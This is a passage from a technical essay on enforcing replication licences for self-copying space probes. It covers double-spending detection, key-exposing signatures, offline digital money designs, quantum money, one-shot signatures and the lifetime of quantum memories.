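In the basic scheme, the bank could frame Alice by inventing a second payment. Chaum and colleagues add a signature from Alice at withdrawal, so the bank can prove double spending only if she did it. They also describe a hidden link between all the coins Alice withdraws together. Spending one twice reveals the link, and the bank can then send shops a blacklist that covers the rest. An issuer could use the same idea to cancel a dishonest holder's unspent licences.

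Exposing an account number is useful only if the bank knows who owns the account. Finney's *Detecting Double Spending*, which explains the scheme for general readers, notes that Alice has to show identification when she opens an account. An issuer would likewise need a register of holders, including offspring built long after launch. If it does not care about holders' privacy, it can write the holder's identity on each licence, which makes the hidden pairs unnecessary.

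### Signatures that expose the signing key

A harsher penalty for reuse is to reveal the signer's key. In *Double-authentication-preventing signatures*, Poettering and Stebila (2015) describe a scheme in which a signer may sign only one message for each named subject. Anyone who sees signatures on two different messages for the same subject can recover the key and forge the signer's signature on anything.

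The scheme was meant for certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the public keys of websites. A government might order an authority to certify a false key for a website to intercept its traffic. With this scheme, the authority could argue that obeying would reveal its signing key to anyone who saw both the genuine and the false certificate. For a replication licence, the subject would be the licence number and the message the child's identity.

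The scheme relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number n, the product of two secret primes. The signer turns the subject into a list of numbers, each with two square roots in the scheme's arithmetic, and reveals one root of each number, chosen according to the digest of the message. If the signer signs a second message for the same subject, it reveals the other root of at least one number, and anyone who has both roots can factor n.

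For example, if n = 77 = 7 × 11, the number 4 has the square roots 2 and 9 modulo 77, because 9² = 81 = 77 + 4. (The scheme treats a number and its negative as the same.) The difference between the roots is 7, which is one of the secret primes.

With 1,024-bit keys, a signature is about 20 kilobytes, and the test program signed in 0.3 seconds and verified in 0.1. Exposure is certain only if the signer generated its key correctly, but an issuer could ensure correct generation by generating the licence keys itself. A long mission would need a different construction, because a large quantum computer could factor n even if no one had signed twice.

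This penalty has a more basic problem when applied to licences. A certificate authority loses its business when its key leaks, but a holder that has used licence 3 twice already has both probes. The leaked key would also let other holders countersign licence 3 and build more probes. The arithmetic example has the same flaw, because anyone who knows s can work out k and answer any challenge.

If honest stations broadcast the evidence immediately, it reaches each star no later than the leaked key does, but a verifier that misses the broadcast may still accept the key. An issuer should therefore choose a secret that identifies the holder, and require a separate key that double use does not expose to authorise construction.

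### When the evidence arrives

If the probes at B and C, which are D light-years apart, use licence 3 at the same moment and both stations broadcast their countersigned statements, each station learns of the conflict after D years. A station halfway between them has both statements after D/2 years, but its warning takes another D/2 years to reach either star, so neither learns of the conflict sooner.

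Meanwhile, the surplus probe may produce offspring of its own. If the unauthorised line doubles every T years, then by the time the evidence arrives it has grown by a factor of

2^(D/T)

The table uses a doubling time of 500 years.

| Distance between the two uses | Growth before the evidence arrives |
|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1.014 times |
| 100 light-years | 1.15 times |
| 500 light-years | 2 times |
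| 5,000 light-years | 1,024 times |
| 50,000 light-years | 10³⁰ times, if nothing else limits growth |

At 10 light-years, 100 surplus probes would have become about 101. A probe that left C at a tenth of the speed of light right after the double use would be one light-year away when the evidence reached C. A radio warning sent at once would overtake the probe about 13 months later, long before it reached another star.

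At 50,000 light-years, the line would run out of room long before it had grown by a factor of 10³⁰. In 50,000 years, probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can spread 5,000 light-years in every direction. If stars are as common there as near the Sun and the Galaxy's disc is about 1,000 light-years thick, that region contains roughly 240 million stars. With one probe per star, the line could keep doubling for only about 12,000 years, until it had around 13 million members. After that, it could grow only as fast as its frontier reached new stars. It could still occupy most of the 240 million stars before anyone at C heard about B.

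Probes moving away from B receive its signal even later. The signal takes D/0.9 years to reach a probe that left C directly away from B at a tenth of the speed of light. For D = 5,000, that is about 5,560 years, long enough for the line to grow by a factor of 2,200 instead of 1,024.

The warning also has to make verifiers refuse further builds. Cooper and colleagues note that even on Earth, it is often difficult to implement timely and reliable ways of cancelling a compromised key. A holder that controls the antenna can block the warning. A verifier could guard against this by refusing to build without a recent all-clear, but it would then have to wait for messages again.

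Detection is therefore most useful over the same short distances at which cross-checking is practical, and neither method is attractive across the Galaxy. In a cluster 20 light-years across, a verifier could either cross-check for up to 40 years and prevent the surplus probe, or permit construction immediately and accept that a surplus line might grow by about 3 percent before the evidence arrived. An issuer that had allowed for some reuse in advance, as with Hoepman's limits on repeated spending, might prefer the faster option.

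### What exposure can deter

Alice has a reason not to double spend, because the bank knows who she is and can take her to court. Kent points out that such penalties are not always enough, partly because each of a customer's agents may claim not to have known what the others were doing.

For probes, that claim could easily be true. In the A-B-C example, the probes at B and C each spend a licence that arrived in a routine backup, and neither knows about the other. Exposing their shared secret also implicates A, which may have done nothing wrong. Cancelling all three probes' licences would limit further growth, but it would punish a copying fault as if it were fraud.

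A penalty deters only an offender that can foresee it and has something to lose. A machine could meet both conditions if its program compares the consequences of its actions. Suppose a holder has ten unspent licences, which the issuer will cancel if it detects reuse. If the conflicting use is 10 light-years away, the news will probably arrive before the holder has spent many of them, so it could lose more builds by cheating than it gains. If the conflicting use is 50,000 light-years away, the holder can spend all ten long before the news arrives, so the penalty won't deter it.

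Even the nearby threat works only if the program gives weight to future builds. A faulty copy may not make the comparison, or the fault may have changed its goals. After tens of thousands of years, the copy that reused the licence will probably have stopped working, so any penalty will fall on its descendants.

People may be easier to deter than probes. If the owner who programmed a fleet to cheat lives near the issuer, a court could impose a fine when the evidence arrives. This is realistic if the evidence takes 10 years to arrive, but not if it takes 50,000 years, because no court has lasted that long.

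Evidence can help an issuer even if it deters nobody. An issuer that releases licences in batches of 100 and learns of seven surplus builds can cut the next batch to 93. It can also identify a design fault and withhold licences from probes that share it. Both responses work only if the evidence arrives between batches and the surplus probes have not multiplied much by then.

### Prevention, detection or both

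Designers of offline money face the same choice. Senn, Judmayer and colleagues (2026) compare 36 digital payment systems in *Systematization of Knowledge*. They divide the offline designs among these, and one other offline design, into those that prevent double spending, those that detect and punish it later, and those that do both.

| Approach | Designs in the survey | Main requirement | Main weakness |
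|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and punish | 5 | Records that identify the double spender | Somebody has to bear the loss until the bank recovers the money |
| Prevent | 1 | Trusted hardware | A compromised device may spend without limit |
| Both | 2 | Trusted hardware and later checks | Both mechanisms add cost, and a broken device can still cheat until the check |

*Digital Euro* (2026), a critique of Europe's planned digital currency, goes further on prevention than the survey does. It argues from the CAP theorem that nobody can rule out offline double spending. This claim is too strong if hardware can confine each coin to one device, which would avoid the theorem in the same way as a divided budget. But the paper is right to doubt the hardware, and it notes that the currency's own designers plan to check for forgeries when users return offline money to their accounts.

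*PayOff* (Beer, Zingg and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. A secure chip holds each user's money and prevents ordinary double spending. When users reconnect, they upload records of their offline payments, and the central bank checks them for conflicts. Beer and colleagues consider this second layer essential because attackers have broken many secure chips, and even chips that keep their secrets often lack protection against rollback. Their design can identify both the creator of counterfeit money and a partner who knowingly accepts it.

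The drawback is that the record grows. After a few days offline, a payment message in PayOff is a few kilobytes long, but after a month it is too large for the short-range radio that phones use for payments. Senn and colleagues also note that in PayOff and one other design, honest users in a chain of payments must prove their innocence if someone double spends. They report that nobody has yet implemented a complete offline system, although Beer and colleagues built a prototype of their own design.

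A probe could easily store the records. A line of 24 generations needs 24 countersignatures, which take up 58 kilobytes with the 2,420-byte signatures mentioned earlier. Compensation is harder to adapt from money to licences. Beer and colleagues' scheme makes the central bank cover any losses from counterfeit money and limits users' balances to keep those losses small. An issuer can limit how many licences each holder has, but paying compensation does not remove a surplus probe.

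PayOff also depends on users reconnecting to the central bank. A line of probes that keeps moving outwards may never report to the issuer, and the only evidence that it used a licence twice may be the birth certificates its members carry.

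## Quantum tokens that cannot be copied

Comparing birth certificates can reveal that a holder signed twice, but only after the surplus probe exists. A key that could sign only once would prevent the second signature. The holder must be unable to copy such a key before signing, which rules out ordinary data. A quantum state might work, because nobody can copy one without already knowing what it is.

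### The no-cloning theorem

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, stored for example in the polarisation of a photon or the magnetic orientation of an atomic nucleus. It can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two called a superposition. Two common superpositions are

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

A single measurement can distinguish 0 from 1, or + from −, but not both. If someone measures a qubit in state + to see whether it is 0 or 1, the two results are equally likely. The measurement also changes the qubit's state to match the result, so the original + state is lost.

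Now imagine a machine that copies 0 and 1 perfectly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine's output for a superposition is the same combination of its outputs for 0 and 1. Given |+⟩, it produces

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

But two separate copies of |+⟩ would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

These are different states, so any machine that copies 0 and 1 correctly must fail on +. This is the no-cloning theorem. The theorem applies only to unknown states, because anyone who knows that a qubit is in state + can prepare as many more as they like.

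### Wiesner's quantum money

*Practical quantum tokens* (Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues, 2026) traces quantum tokens to banknotes that the physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed in 1983. Each note has a serial number and a row of qubits, and the bank keeps a secret list of the qubits' states.

Suppose a note has four qubits in the states 1, +, 0 and −. The bank tests the first and third for 0 or 1, and the second and fourth for + or −. A genuine note always gives the expected results, and the tests leave it unchanged.

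A forger does not know which test suits which qubit. If it tests all four for 0 or 1, it reads the first and third correctly but gets random results for the other two. If it then makes two notes from these results, each note has a 1/2 chance of passing at each of the two wrong qubits, so each note passes with probability 1/4 and both pass with probability 1/16. When the bank chooses the states at random, even the best strategy gets two notes accepted with a probability of 3/4 per qubit. For 100 qubits, the probability that both notes pass is about one in 3 trillion.

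These banknotes would make poor licences, because every verifier would need the bank's secret list. The list is data, so a routine backup would copy it, and a holder that read it could make any number of notes. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, describe a series of stronger designs:

- **Public-key quantum money.** Anyone can check a note, but only the bank can make one.
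- **Quantum lightning.** Anyone can make a note, but nobody, including its maker, can produce two with the same serial number.
- **One-shot signatures.** The note also serves as a key that signs one message and destroys itself in the process.

The last design suits licences best because signing uses up the key automatically. If a verifier only inspected a banknote, it would have to confiscate the note afterwards to stop the holder from spending it again.

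### When unforgeable tokens are worth having

Kent argues that quantum money has little advantage where shops can check with one another almost instantly, because cross-checking prevents double spending just as well and may always be cheaper. Unforgeable tokens matter most where cross-checking is too slow. Nobody can present such a token at two spacelike separated points, so a recipient can accept it without asking anyone else.

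By that argument, replication licences are an almost ideal use for quantum tokens. But the tokens would be much harder to keep over the distances that make them useful. A financial trader might need to store a token for seconds or hours, while a probe crossing 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light would have to store it for a century.

### Signature tokens and one-shot signatures

A signature token is a quantum key that can sign any one message of the user's choice. A trusted party creates it, and could presumably create others. One-shot signatures remove the need for that trust, because even the party that generates a key cannot sign twice with it. This matters for probes, which would have to generate keys far from the issuer. A one-shot scheme consists of four algorithms:

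1. **Setup.** A trusted party publishes a set of programs that everyone uses. The issuer could do this before launch and give every probe and verifier a copy.
2. **Key generation.** The holder's quantum computer produces a public key, which is ordinary data, and a signing key, which is a quantum state.
3. **Signing.** The holder measures the signing key in a way that depends on the message. The result is a signature made of ordinary bits, and the measurement destroys the key.
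4. **Verification.** An ordinary computer checks the public key, the message and the signature.

The scheme is secure if no practical quantum computer has more than a negligible chance of producing one public key with valid signatures on two different messages, even when the attacker chooses how to generate the key.

A toy version shows how a measurement can sign. The public programs assign every possible input a label and a point, which is a string of bits. Many inputs share each label, but no two inputs share both the label and the point. To generate a key, the holder prepares a superposition of all inputs, computes their labels and points, erases the inputs, and measures only the label. The label it finds is random and becomes the public key. What remains is a superposition of all the points with that label, such as

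(|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩ + |111⟩)/2

A signature on a bit is any of these points that starts with that bit. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) gives a simple way to sign. To sign 0, the holder measures only the first bit. If the result is 0, the state is a superposition of 001 and 010, and measuring the other bits yields one of them, say 010. If the result is 1, the holder can use one of the public programs to restore the full superposition and try again. Signing takes two attempts on average.

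Once the holder has measured the whole point, only 010 is left. Signing 1 would require 100 or 111, and the holder has nothing that reveals either. The holder could guess in this toy example, but a real scheme hides an enormous number of valid points among vastly more invalid strings. Generating another key does not help, because it will almost certainly have a different label.

The setup's public programs contain a key that must stay hidden, because leaking information about it could allow forgeries, as Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues note in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). Trusting the issuer with this key adds little risk, since the issuer can already license as many probes as it wants. The serious danger is that a holder could extract the key from the programs and then sign without limit.

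### From a flawed proof to a working construction

In *One-shot signatures and applications to hybrid quantum/classical authentication* (2020), Amos, Georgiou and colleagues proposed one-shot signatures and a way to build them. The paper included a proof of security in an idealised model where anyone can run the public programs but nobody can look inside them.

In 2023 another researcher found a fatal bug in the proof, and the team retracted it. The bug did not lead to an attack, so the scheme may still be secure. But Shmueli and Zhandry think the original approach is probably beyond repair, because even in the simplest case its main technique cannot show that it is hard to find two inputs with the same label.

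Their own construction, from 2025, assigns the points differently. In the 2020 scheme, the sets of points had to fit together without overlapping, which made them depend on one another in ways that were difficult to analyse. Shmueli and Zhandry instead give each label its own random set in a much larger space. They proved the new scheme secure in the idealised model without further assumptions. For real programs, the proof relies on three:

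- **Indistinguishability obfuscation.** It is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.
- **One-way functions.** Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- **Learning with errors.** It is hard to recover secret numbers from many linear equations that contain small random errors.

The obfuscation and the one-way functions must also withstand attackers with far more computing power than cryptographers usually allow for.

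*A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, October 2025) presents a simpler scheme, which looks for the message in the point, as in the toy example, rather than in the input, as the earlier scheme did. This lets it sign a long message with one quantum state instead of a separate group of states for each bit. Signing also never fails, while the earlier scheme had a tiny chance of failure.

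Shmueli and Zhandry reduced the quantum memory further in November 2025. The table shows how the size of a signing key grows with λ, the security parameter. Breaking the scheme takes roughly 2^λ steps, and λ is commonly set to 128. The last column ignores constant factors, so it shows only the scale of the improvement.

| Scheme | Growth in qubits | With λ = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Shmueli and Zhandry's first construction, by Huang and Vaikuntanathan's count | λ⁴ | 268 million |
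| Huang and Vaikuntanathan, October 2025 | λ² | 16,384 |
| Shmueli and Zhandry, November 2025, in the idealised model | λ | 128 |

Shmueli and Zhandry put their first construction at λ³ rather than λ⁴. With real programs, their November scheme needs on the order of λ or λ² qubits, depending on the assumptions. The two teams have since merged their work in *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026).

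Nobody can yet run a secure version. Muraleedharan and colleagues designed complete circuits for a simplified scheme but left out the obfuscation, because current methods would make the programs far too large. For λ = 128, their formulas give a signing key of about 33,000 qubits. They also found that their simplification allows a new attack, in which a holder links two runs of key generation to obtain two signing keys for one public key. A secure version would need protection against this attack.

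### Why a quantum program can run more than once

One-time memories could hide the issuer's signing key in a program that runs only once. Quantum states cannot in general replace those devices, because a user can recover the program after each run, as Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila showed in *Quantum one-time programs*.

Take a quantum program that adds the secret number 5 to its input:

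1. The user runs the program on 2 without measuring anything until the end.
2. The output is certain to be 7, so measuring it does not disturb the state.
3. The user reverses every step of the computation, which restores the original program.
4. The user runs the program again on 3.

The user never copies the program, so the no-cloning theorem does not prevent this. Encryption does not help either, because the user only needs to be able to run the program and reverse it.

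The attack fails against signing tokens because their output is random. In the toy example, a signature on 0 could be either 001 or 010. Measuring it selects one of them, and the user cannot reverse this. Gupte and colleagues add that signing tokens also have a weaker security requirement. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila required that a user learn nothing beyond the result of a single run, which is impossible even for most programs with random outputs. A signing token only has to prevent the user from producing two valid signatures. That is enough for a licence, as long as each build requires a different signature.

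### Licence 3 with a one-shot key

Suppose the probe at A generates a one-shot key before launch, and the issuer includes the public key in licence 3. To use the licence, a holder must sign a statement that names the child.

When probe A copies its memory into B and C, both receive the licence and the public key, but neither can sign because the signing key is a quantum state that stays at A. If A physically gives that state to B, only B can sign. Whichever probe holds the key can authorise child X or child Y, but not both. This limit holds at any distance and requires no messages. Rolling back the holder's memory does not let it sign again, because there is no earlier copy of the quantum state to restore.

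However, the signature is ordinary data, so A can send it to both B and C. As with countersigned builds, if the child's name is only a software key, both stations can load that key into a new probe, so one signature authorises two builds.

The statement must therefore name something that exists in only one place, such as a verifier chip with a physical unclonable function. Before releasing the rest of the machinery, the local verifier sends the chip a random number and requires a signed reply within a second. A station at C cannot pass this test with a chip at B, because relaying the number would take years. Like an identity module, the chip needs a fuse that it burns when the build starts. Otherwise, a holder could move the chip to another build and reuse the signature.

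The statement could also name a star, and the record there would mark the signature as spent. This improves on a licence valid at only one star because the holder can choose the star on arrival, instead of the issuer having to choose it before launch.

| What the signature names | What else is needed | How reuse could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A software key | A way to keep the key from being copied | The holder loads the same key into several children |
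| A child's verifier chip | An unclonable identity and a fuse | The holder clones the chip or resets it |
| A star | A verifier that knows its location, and one lasting record | The holder deceives the verifier, or the record is lost |

One-shot keys reduce what an issuer has to trust, because the holder's key needs no protection against copying. Trusted hardware is still needed to protect the child's chip or the star's record from being copied.

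### Keys for the next generation

A child also needs permission to build its own offspring. Shmueli and Zhandry describe how one user can pay another in quantum money by sending only ordinary messages. The recipient generates a new one-shot key and sends its public key to the payer, who signs it. Signing destroys the payer's key, so only the recipient can make the next payment.

The same step can divide a replication budget. Suppose a probe has a one-shot key to which the issuer has assigned 1,000 rights:

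1. The probe generates a new key for itself. With its old key, it signs a statement that names the child's chip and assigns the remaining 999 rights to the new key.
2. Once the child is working, it generates its own key and gives the parent the public part.
3. The parent generates another key for itself. It then signs a second statement, which assigns 499 rights to the child's key and 500 to its own.

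A verifier checks that the numbers in each statement add up and that the chain of signatures leads back to the issuer. The parent cannot later divide the same 999 rights differently, because it has used up the key that controlled them. Copying the statements does no harm, since every copy assigns the rights to the same two keys. Only the build has to name a physical object.

Ordinary budgets failed because copying a probe's full state also copied its rights. Quantum tokens solve this problem because they cannot be copied. With two offspring per probe, a line of 24 generations would need up to 96 statements. At the sizes Muraleedharan and colleagues give, these would take up about a megabyte in total.

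In *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026) go further and build a whole program that can run only k times. The user cannot return it to an earlier state or split it into two working copies, but can transfer it to someone else with ordinary messages. Its size hardly grows with k, so allowing many runs would not need many more qubits than allowing a few. So far, the proof covers only the idealised model.

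Each child needs a quantum computer to generate and use its keys, so the parent must be able to build one. The verifiers can be ordinary computers. The issuer does not have to send any quantum state, but the child's key has to survive until the child reaches the next star and builds. If the parent instead kept the rights and sent them by radio later, it would have to preserve its own key for just as long.

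### How long quantum memories last

Kukharchyk and colleagues call quantum memory a key unsolved challenge for quantum tokens. *Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (Sa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three measures of how long a memory lasts. The coherence time is how long the memory's atoms can sustain a superposition before it largely fades. The light storage time is how long the memory can store an ordinary pulse of light, and the quantum storage time is how long it can store a signal as weak as a single photon.

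| Memory | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal containing europium | Coherence time | About 6 hours |
| Crystal containing europium | Light storage time | 52.9 minutes |
| Crystal containing europium | Storage of signals at the single-photon level | Minutes |
| Single ytterbium ion in a trap | Coherence time | Over 1 hour (estimate) |
| Group of spins in diamond | Coherence time | 63 seconds |
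| Superconducting circuit | Coherence time | Above 0.3 milliseconds |

The first three results come from Sa and colleagues and the others from *Quantum-Memory Forensics for Tampered Quantum Seals* (2026). Single photons are the hardest to store because long storage takes thousands of control pulses, and small errors in them add noise that can drown out a weak signal. The figure for the ytterbium ion is extrapolated from 16 minutes of data. *Quantum-Memory Forensics* estimates that such an ion could keep one qubit usable for about 20 minutes.

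Kukharchyk and colleagues report a recent record coherence time of up to 18 hours, and *Optical Quantum Memory Processing for Quantum Hashing* (2026) lists a 2025 paper on nuclear spins whose coherence times exceeded 10 hours. Sa and colleagues describe six hours as the longest coherence time known in any material.

A century is about 49,000 times as long as 18 hours. The gap is much wider for a complete key, because any of its qubits can fail. If 33,000 qubits each had an 18-hour coherence time and failed independently, the first error would occur after about two seconds on average.

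### Error correction over a century

Quantum error correction spreads the state of one qubit over many physical qubits. A computer repeatedly checks how these relate to one another, which reveals errors without revealing the stored state. It can then reverse the errors. The no-cloning theorem allows this because the state is not copied. The memory can last much longer than the individual qubits in it.

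If the computer checks every qubit in a 33,000-qubit key a million times per second, it makes about 10²⁰ qubit checks in a century. To keep the chance of any uncorrected error below 1 percent over that time, uncorrected errors must occur in fewer than one in 10²² checks.

In theory, adding physical qubits can reduce the error rate to almost any level. Stambler (2025), in *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement*, notes that this requires relatively few extra qubits if the noise follows a simple random pattern. But real noise does not, especially over long periods. A burst of radiation, for example, could damage many qubits at once, and standard methods handle such clustered errors less well than scattered ones.

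Error correction also needs power throughout the flight, and many quantum memories have to stay within a few degrees of absolute zero. A brief power cut could destroy a quantum key, whereas a physical unclonable function or a burned fuse can survive while a probe is dormant.

### Replacing keys before they fail

Shmueli and Zhandry mention that one-shot signatures can reduce how long a quantum state has to last. Every hour, a holder could transfer its rights to itself by generating a new key and using the old one to sign the new public key. No key would have to last more than an hour, and the chain of signatures, which is ordinary data, would preserve the permission for the whole voyage.

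Replacing a key every hour for a century takes 876,600 signatures. If each replacement has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the holder has a 58 percent chance of losing its rights in that time. Nobody can back up a one-shot key, but the holder can safely spread its rights over several keys. Suppose it uses 11 keys, and verifiers accept any statement signed by at least six. Two conflicting statements would need 12 signatures, but the keys can produce only 11 because each can sign only once. Up to five keys can fail in any hour without the holder losing its rights, because it replaces the full set at the next transfer.

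If each key independently has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing the rights within a century is about four in 10 billion. The computer can then tolerate an uncorrected error in about one in 10¹⁷ qubit-checks, which is 100,000 times the rate it could tolerate if a single key had to last the whole flight. The chain of statements would take up about 61 gigabytes, and the verifier at the destination would have to check all of it.

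The weak point is the assumption that the keys fail independently, because a power cut longer than they can survive would destroy all 11. The rights would be permanently gone, like those of a lost probe, so this failure can only reduce the number of probes.

### Tokens that avoid long-term quantum memory

Some quantum tokens need no quantum memory. Jiang and colleagues tested a scheme in which the holder measures the token as soon as it arrives and keeps only the results. In a simplified version, the issuer sends qubits in Wiesner's four states. The holder tests every qubit for 0 or 1 to make the token valid at B, or for + or − to make it valid at C. Each verifier knows which states the issuer sent, and checks only the results for qubits sent in one of the two states that its star's test distinguishes. The holder cannot have correct results for both stars, because each test destroys the information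 needed for the other.

*Practical quantum tokens without quantum memories and experimental tests* (2021) extends the method to many places. But verifiers must know the secret states, so a holder that opened one verifier could forge results for any star. The holder must also receive the qubits from the issuer over a short-range link, which in practice means before launch. A licence that names one star prevents the same reuse without quantum equipment.

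Stambler keeps the choice open for longer by chaining short-lived tokens. Each time the holder runs a one-time program, it either gives the final answer or produces the next program in the chain. The holder can therefore wait as long as it likes before choosing an input, and no quantum state has to last beyond the next step. Stambler also runs many tokens in parallel and accepts the majority result, so individual tokens can be unreliable as long as separate pieces of hardware fail independently.

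This approach needs a device that accepts ordinary inputs but rejects superpositions, since a user could otherwise run a program, reverse it and run it again. Stambler suggests trusted hardware or a trusted third party, and a probe far from home would have to use hardware. The device needs no record of past runs, so rolling back its memory would not allow reuse. It must keep its secret data secure for the whole mission, however, because a holder that extracted the data could run the programs any number of times.
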